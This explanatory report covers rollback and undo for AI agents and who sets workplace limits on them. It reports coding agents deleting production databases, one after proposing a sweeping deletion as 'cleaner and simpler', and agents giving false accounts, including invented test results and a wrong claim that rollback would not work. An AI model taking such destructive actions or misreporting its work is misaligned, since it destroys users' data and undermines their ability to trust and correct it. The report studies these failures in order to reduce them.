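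*Cordon* (2026) combines these methods into one rule. The software rolls back local changes if a job fails, and holds back effects outside the system until it has checked the job against the user's request and the agent's authority. Once those effects happen, the software can only record them or compensate for them.

Deletions can also be made reversible by delaying them. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a software company, deleted a live database hosted by Railway. Railway's website already let customers reverse such a deletion for 48 hours, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data after first indicating that it couldn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. It now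 applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through either the website or the programming interface.

### Staging file changes in YoloFS

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, stages an agent's changes but shows them to the agent as if they were real, so the agent can keep working with the edited files. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. Only the user can accept the changes at the end.

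The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, one program that claimed to check code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks without being told to look for it. After the code checker ran, the agent saw that two files were missing, judged this unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. In one, a script copied the project's source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The changes remained staged, so the user could still have rejected them.

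These results suggest that agents can correct many of their own mistakes if the software shows them what they did. But the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how many users would have rejected the last three changes. A user who glances at the list might accept them for the same reason the agent did.

On the study's 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex, using its ordinary sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 interruptions, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is undo, not fewer interruptions.

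YoloFS stages only files. If a command sends an email or changes a record on another company's server, discarding the staged files doesn't reverse it. Once the user accepts the changes, they need an ordinary backup to restore the old versions.

### Undo in cloud services and web applications

Few systems for agents offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments, were rarer still.

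Cloud services are a promising place to undo agents' mistakes, because many already record how a system should be set up and can return it to that setup. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents that repair faulty cloud services. Before a repair, the system records the current state and scores how bad the fault is by counting alerts, broken service promises and failed machines. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is worse afterwards, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30, and undoing the repair brings it back to 15.

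STRATUS, a system of AI agents that repairs faults, allows only actions that can be undone. It refuses other destructive actions or converts them into reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit undo with much of this, since the agents could try a repair, reverse it and try another. STRATUS also differed from the earlier agents in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo. STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, which avoids the problem of undoing a change after others have built on it. An office where 50 people work in the same records can't do this.

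Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery in simulated customer service for an online shop, making tool calls fail at random 30% of the time. An agent using Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, compared with 7% or less for most alternatives. But an agent that returned to a saved point and repeated the steps completed 53%, which is not clearly different from the Atomix result. This simpler method may therefore be enough for changes to a database, though it led to many unwanted emails in the other test.

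Mistakes on websites are harder to undo because most sites have no general undo function. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a browsing agent that returns to an earlier page by repeating its steps in a separate tab. The agent compares each page with a saved copy and switches to the new tab only if every page matches. This can recover a search with the right filters, but it doesn't cancel an order the agent has already submitted.

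*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that works across web, mobile and desktop applications. The user lists what should change and what must stay the same, such as moving a meeting without touching a flight booking. A separate model checks the screen afterwards, and the interface marks each action as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible. In an automated test, TaskVM met these requirements more often than agents that worked from a list of steps, but it used more computation.

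### The course database that came back

The best documented deletion is one the data's owner described himself. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code on February 26, 2026, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata.

Grigorev managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a file listing what already exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new equipment, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

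While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current list with the old one, which described the real course platform. It then proposed deleting everything on the list with a single command, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev hadn't noticed the switch and thought this sounded reasonable, so he let the command run. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings.

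The deletion also removed the database's automatic nightly backups. Grigorev could see a record of the previous night's backup but couldn't open it. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff found a copy that didn't appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion and the recovery.

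Grigorev got his data back because of a copy he didn't know existed. A single command could delete both the database and its ordinary backups. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it to confirm that the backup works. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

An agent can also be wrong about whether its mistakes can be undone. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

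### How often people recover

Zhong and colleagues' broader incident study covers 207 public reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. The percentages below leave out reports without the relevant information.

| Question | Answer | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Could the user recover? | Easily | 31% |
| | With a lot of work | 29% |
| | No, or only in part | 40% |
| How did the agent react? | It carried on as if nothing had happened | 68% |
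| | It recognized the harm and apologized | 21% |
| | It gave a false account | 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately | 83% |
| | Later | 10% |
| | Never | 8% |

The 40% consists of 23% who lost everything affected and 17% who lost part of it, often work they hadn't yet saved in Git. Easy recoveries usually took one Git command. False accounts included invented test results and recovery steps.

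The way these cases became public distorts the figures. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to report it, so the share of permanent losses is probably much lower in everyday use. Bad losses also attract press coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The share of users who noticed at once is probably too high, since people can't report damage they haven't seen. The cases users never noticed came from security researchers and mostly involved stolen passwords or keys.

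A user can notice an agent's mistake immediately and still be too late to prevent the damage. If an agent wipes a drive, for example, only a backup can help.

### Undo is worth little if nobody notices

A simple formula shows how undo and attention depend on each other. Let p be the chance that the agent makes an error, d the chance that someone notices in time, U the cost of undoing the error and L the loss if nobody does. Then:

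Expected loss = p × [d × U + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose an agent updates the price list that a company sends to its clients, and each update has a 2% chance of a serious error. Restoring the old list costs €50 in staff time. If clients order at the wrong prices first, the company loses €5,000. If the error can't be undone, the expected loss per update is 2% of €5,000, or €100.

| Chance of noticing in time | Expected loss with undo | Expected loss if undo cost nothing |
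|---|---|---|
| 90% | €10.90 | €10.00 |
| 50% | €50.50 | €50.00 |
| 10% | €90.10 | €90.00 |

Undo removes almost 90% of the expected loss when staff notice nine errors in ten, but only about 10% when they notice one in ten. At the lower rate, making undo free would save the company only another €0.10 per update, while raising the chance of noticing an error from 10% to 50% would save €39.60.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever undoing an error costs much less than leaving it. A company that already has good backups should therefore spend its next euro on detection. It could hold the new list for a day before clients see it, which gives people more time to check it, or show an employee every price that changed by more than 10%, which leaves less to read. Both measures raise d.

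### Could easy undo make people careless?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that a rollback service could make users less careful, because they have less reason to watch an agent if someone else will reverse its mistakes. Whoever runs the service then bears the consequences of their inattention. This is an argument about incentives, which the paper doesn't test. The YoloFS experiments can't show whether users would become less careful either, because a program played the user and answered each request by a fixed policy.

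The closest evidence comes from the TaskVM study, in which Yang and colleagues had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat-based agent. The researchers replayed the same agent actions in each so that the results were equal. People still trusted TaskVM more and felt more able to recover from mistakes. The added trust might lead people to check less, but it could also be sensible, since TaskVM showed them which actions they could reverse. The ratings don't show whether anyone missed more errors.

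Grigorev's experience suggests that just believing that a backup exists can have this effect, though one person's account can't show how common this is. He wrote that he had relied too much on both the agent and "backups that I assumed existed".

Undo would still help if staff became somewhat less careful. Suppose the staff in the price list example relax, and their chance of noticing an error in time falls from 90% to 60%. The expected loss rises from €10.90 to €40.60, still well below the €100 the company would lose without undo. The company would be worse off than without undo only if the agent also made more than about two and a half times as many errors, perhaps because staff began giving it tasks they would once have done themselves.

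The danger of carelessness is greater with emails and payments, because a user who is used to undo may forget that it doesn't apply to them. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same agent with the same planted errors, some reversible and some not, and giving only one group an undo button. If that group let more of the irreversible errors through, easy undo would be making people careless about errors it can't fix.

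## Who decides the limits in a workplace?

When a company manages its agents centrally, the employer sets the outer limits, and the person using an agent can choose only among the settings that remain. A worker may therefore be held responsible for a decision they had no power to change. The people whose data or money the agent handles usually have no settings to choose from.

Suppose the office worker also uses an agent to check colleagues' expense claims. The finance department has set it to reject any claim without a receipt. The agent rejects a colleague's €180 taxi claim because the driver couldn't print a receipt, and the colleague complains to the office worker. Finance chose the rule and the colleague loses the money, but the office worker has to explain the decision.

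### What an employer can lock

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of central setting for Codex. Requirements are limits that users can't override. They can cover when the agent must ask for approval, who or what reviews its requests, which sandbox it runs in, and which outside tools it may connect to. If a user's own settings conflict with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts.

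A requirement can still leave the user some choice. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, but they can choose one that only allows reading or one that also allows changes to the workspace.

An administrator can set Claude Code to apply only the organization's permission rules, according to *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor. Employees then can't allow commands the company hasn't allowed or add bans of their own. An employee who never wants the agent to open a particular client's folder would have to ask the administrator for that rule.

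A company can also set different limits for different departments. *Codex Enterprise Admin Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which engineers get broad access and finance and legal staff get tighter limits. Mistakes are easy to make because Codex applies the first policy that matches a user. If the engineering policy comes first, a lawyer who also belongs to the engineering group gets the engineers' access. Each policy also has to be complete. If the legal department's policy leaves out a setting, Codex uses its own default, even if the company's general policy is stricter.

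| Party | What they can usually change | What they usually can't change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker | Which settings exist and how they start out | Who may open a company's own records |
| The employer | Requirements and defaults for each group of staff, and which accounts the agent can reach | Safeguards the maker has fixed |
| The person using the agent | Settings the employer left open, instructions for the task, answers to approval requests | The employer's requirements |
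| The person affected | Nothing in the agent itself, though they can complain or ask for a correction | Any of the settings above |

### What organizations report

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how tightly companies control their agents, partly because their respondents and questions differed. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reported in June that most organizations limit agents' autonomy. The figures come from *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals that Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, ran itself in late April. Of the respondents, 63% rarely or never let agents work entirely on their own, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

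But Stack Overflow asked people about their own workflows, not their employers' rules. According to a repost of the article on the site traeai, the question was whether they "currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention". In the repost, 36% answered "never" and 24% "rarely", which adds up to 60%, not 63%. Answering "never" meant saying they reviewed everything "before an agent makes any changes or accesses any files". Some probably overstated their care, since most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved some actions without close review. Even a developer who does check everything may work for a company that sets no limits.

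Managers at large companies describe much more independent systems. The consulting company Avanade, which sells AI services, published a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers in 11 markets (Gadgets Magazine, *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL*, 2026). In the survey, run by the research firm Vanson Bourne, managers reported how independently five types of AI could act in their own teams. For each type, 54% to 59% said the systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

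Those figures combine software with very different amounts of freedom. Software that copies invoice numbers between two forms acts within set rules without routine review, and companies used it long before AI agents. Only one of the five types explicitly included agents, and it also covered conversational AI such as chatbots. The survey therefore doesn't show that more than half of large companies let AI agents work unsupervised.

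The 87% figure in Pogorelec's headline is also hard to interpret. The article doesn't quote the questions, and it uses the figure both for managers who said their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI and for managers who said AI projects need faster authorization. Managers may well want both, since a company can approve projects quickly and still monitor them closely. A more specific result is that 25% of those whose companies had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions. 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

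Employees also build agents. Clutch, a business directory, surveyed more than 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reported that 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded. Of those who succeeded, 91% said their agents could reach company data, and 49% said this included data about employees. If the 49% refers to everyone who built an agent, about 30% of all the workers surveyed had given an agent access to data about employees.

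That share seems too high for workers in general. In Stack Overflow's survey a few months earlier, only 59% of a mostly technical group used agents at work. Clutch may have reached unusually keen users, or its respondents may have counted simple writing assistants as agents. It's hard to tell, because Tilo's article doesn't give the wording of the questions. Clutch also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it lists AI agencies for hire and advertises that list in its research, including Hicklen's *Winners, Losers, and the Real Impact of AI on Workers*.

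The 49% also doesn't show how much of the access was improper, since someone in a personnel department may need an agent that reads employee records. 71% of workers said their employers encouraged them to build agents, so not all of this access comes from staff breaking rules. An employer that encourages agents without restricting the accounts they connect to leaves each employee to set the limits. A colleague whose salary is recorded in one of those accounts may never learn that an agent can read it.

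Approving a product centrally doesn't solve this problem by itself. BlackFog, a security company, commissioned a survey of 400 people responsible for IT security at large British and American companies. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, of the organizations that had suffered a data incident, 77% said a company-approved AI tool was involved. Staff probably use approved tools more than others, so this doesn't mean that approved tools are more dangerous, but it does suggest that an employer also has to limit what an approved tool can reach.

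### Answering for a decision the system made

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) examines what happens when the person who is accountable for a system didn't choose its limits. The researchers interviewed 16 US workers for about an hour and a half each: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. All had used their system for at least three months and demonstrated it during the interview.

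The doctors kept the final decision. Their software flagged possible problems on scans or suggested diagnoses, and they mainly wanted to know when it might be unreliable. One radiologist wanted a warning when a scan's quality limited the software's ability to find a bleed.

The bank workers had less power. Automated systems approved or denied loans, and the workers had to tell the customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite decisions and couldn't explain why. Two branch managers thought the system had unfairly judged bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or medical-insurance problems. They had few ways to add this context or change the result.

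In the management group, software assigned shifts, allocated resources or recommended what to do. Staff could sometimes go against the software, but they had to defend doing so. A recruiting director said that after the AI made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a restaurant or shop chain said someone came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system.

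Lee and colleagues call this gap "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to an AI system. They found the clearest cases in banking. Interviews with 16 people can show that the gap exists and how it feels to the workers affected, but the sample is too small to show how common it is. The evidence for each type of authority also came mostly from one industry, so some differences may reflect banking or medicine rather than the software.

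These were mostly decision tools, not general agents. Lee and colleagues published other results from the same interviews in 2024, so the interviews took place that year or earlier. The gap could be wider with general agents, which can take many more kinds of action on a worker's behalf, but the interviews didn't test this.

An undo button wouldn't have helped the bank workers unless the bank had let them use it. The same is true of the rejected taxi claim. The expense software may be able to reopen a claim in one click, but if finance alone has permission to do that, the office worker can only forward the complaint. The worker's own permission menu might let them stop the agent from reading their mailbox, but it doesn't let them change finance's rule about receipts.

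Formal permission to reopen claims may not be enough. The office worker may let a bad decision stand if they have to justify each reopened claim to a manager who tracks the rejection rate. They also need to know why the agent rejected a claim to tell a mistake from a correct refusal. The colleague needs a way to reach someone who can change the result.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of this gap for uses it classifies as high-risk. These include software for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring staff, and most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Developers must design such systems so that the person overseeing them can override or reverse their outputs and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must inform affected workers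 and their representatives before using such a system at work.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so an employer needs to check which date now applies. An agent that only organizes an inbox or books a flight would generally fall outside the high-risk category.

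US rules vary by state and industry. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) reviews laws and bills that require a person to take part in automated decisions. Under a law that Washington State passed in 2026, a physician will have to check an algorithm's decision before a patient can lose a healthcare benefit because of it. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions. Khan warns that under the weakest rules, even a cursory review can be a way around the requirements.

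These laws concern oversight of particular decisions and don't give workers a general right to know about agents. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. That requirement doesn't obviously cover an agent that reads a colleague's file while preparing a report.

Some proposals would give workers more authority. The federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers reject a clinical system's output when they judge that this is best for the patient. One California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of that bill would have banned performance measures that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. That version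 came closest to addressing the recruiting director's problem, because a right to override does little for workers who expect to be penalized for using it. In August 2026, Khan described all three proposals as bills that had not been enacted.

### Central limits and a say for workers

Employers have good reasons to set limits centrally. If an agent exposes client data, the company may have to notify clients, deal with privacy complaints and answer its insurer's questions. Workers may also not know what their agents can access. Although 74% of the workers in Clutch's survey said they knew exactly, Clutch points out that an agent connected to several systems may have more access than its builder realizes. A central ban also still applies when a tired employee approves requests without reading them.

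One person's exception can also disrupt other people's work. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when staff ignore the scheduling system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". An employee who sees only their own shift may not know which deliveries depend on it.

But workers often know things that an administrator doesn't, such as why a customer went bankrupt or why a taxi receipt is missing. They also have to deal with the customer or colleague afterwards. If they have no say in the limits, they may go around them. In Avanade's survey, a healthcare manager in Canada said that "blocking access doesn't work" and admitted uploading company information to a personal AI app. That is one person's account, but 31% of the managers surveyed reported that unapproved tools were in use. A ban that drives staff to such tools can leave the employer with less control than a looser rule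 would.

Some limits can protect the company without taking much away from the worker. Igor Epshteyn, the head of a software company, suggested in Clutch's report that an agent could have permission to draft an email but not to send it. The worker still gets most of the time savings and decides what gets sent.

An employer can also keep control of access while letting workers correct results. Opening the payroll folder to an agent exposes the data of everyone in it, so one employee shouldn't be able to allow that alone. Reopening a €180 expense claim risks little, and the person who hears the complaint is well placed to judge it. Finance could set a maximum amount for claims the office worker can reopen, and review a log of those decisions each month.
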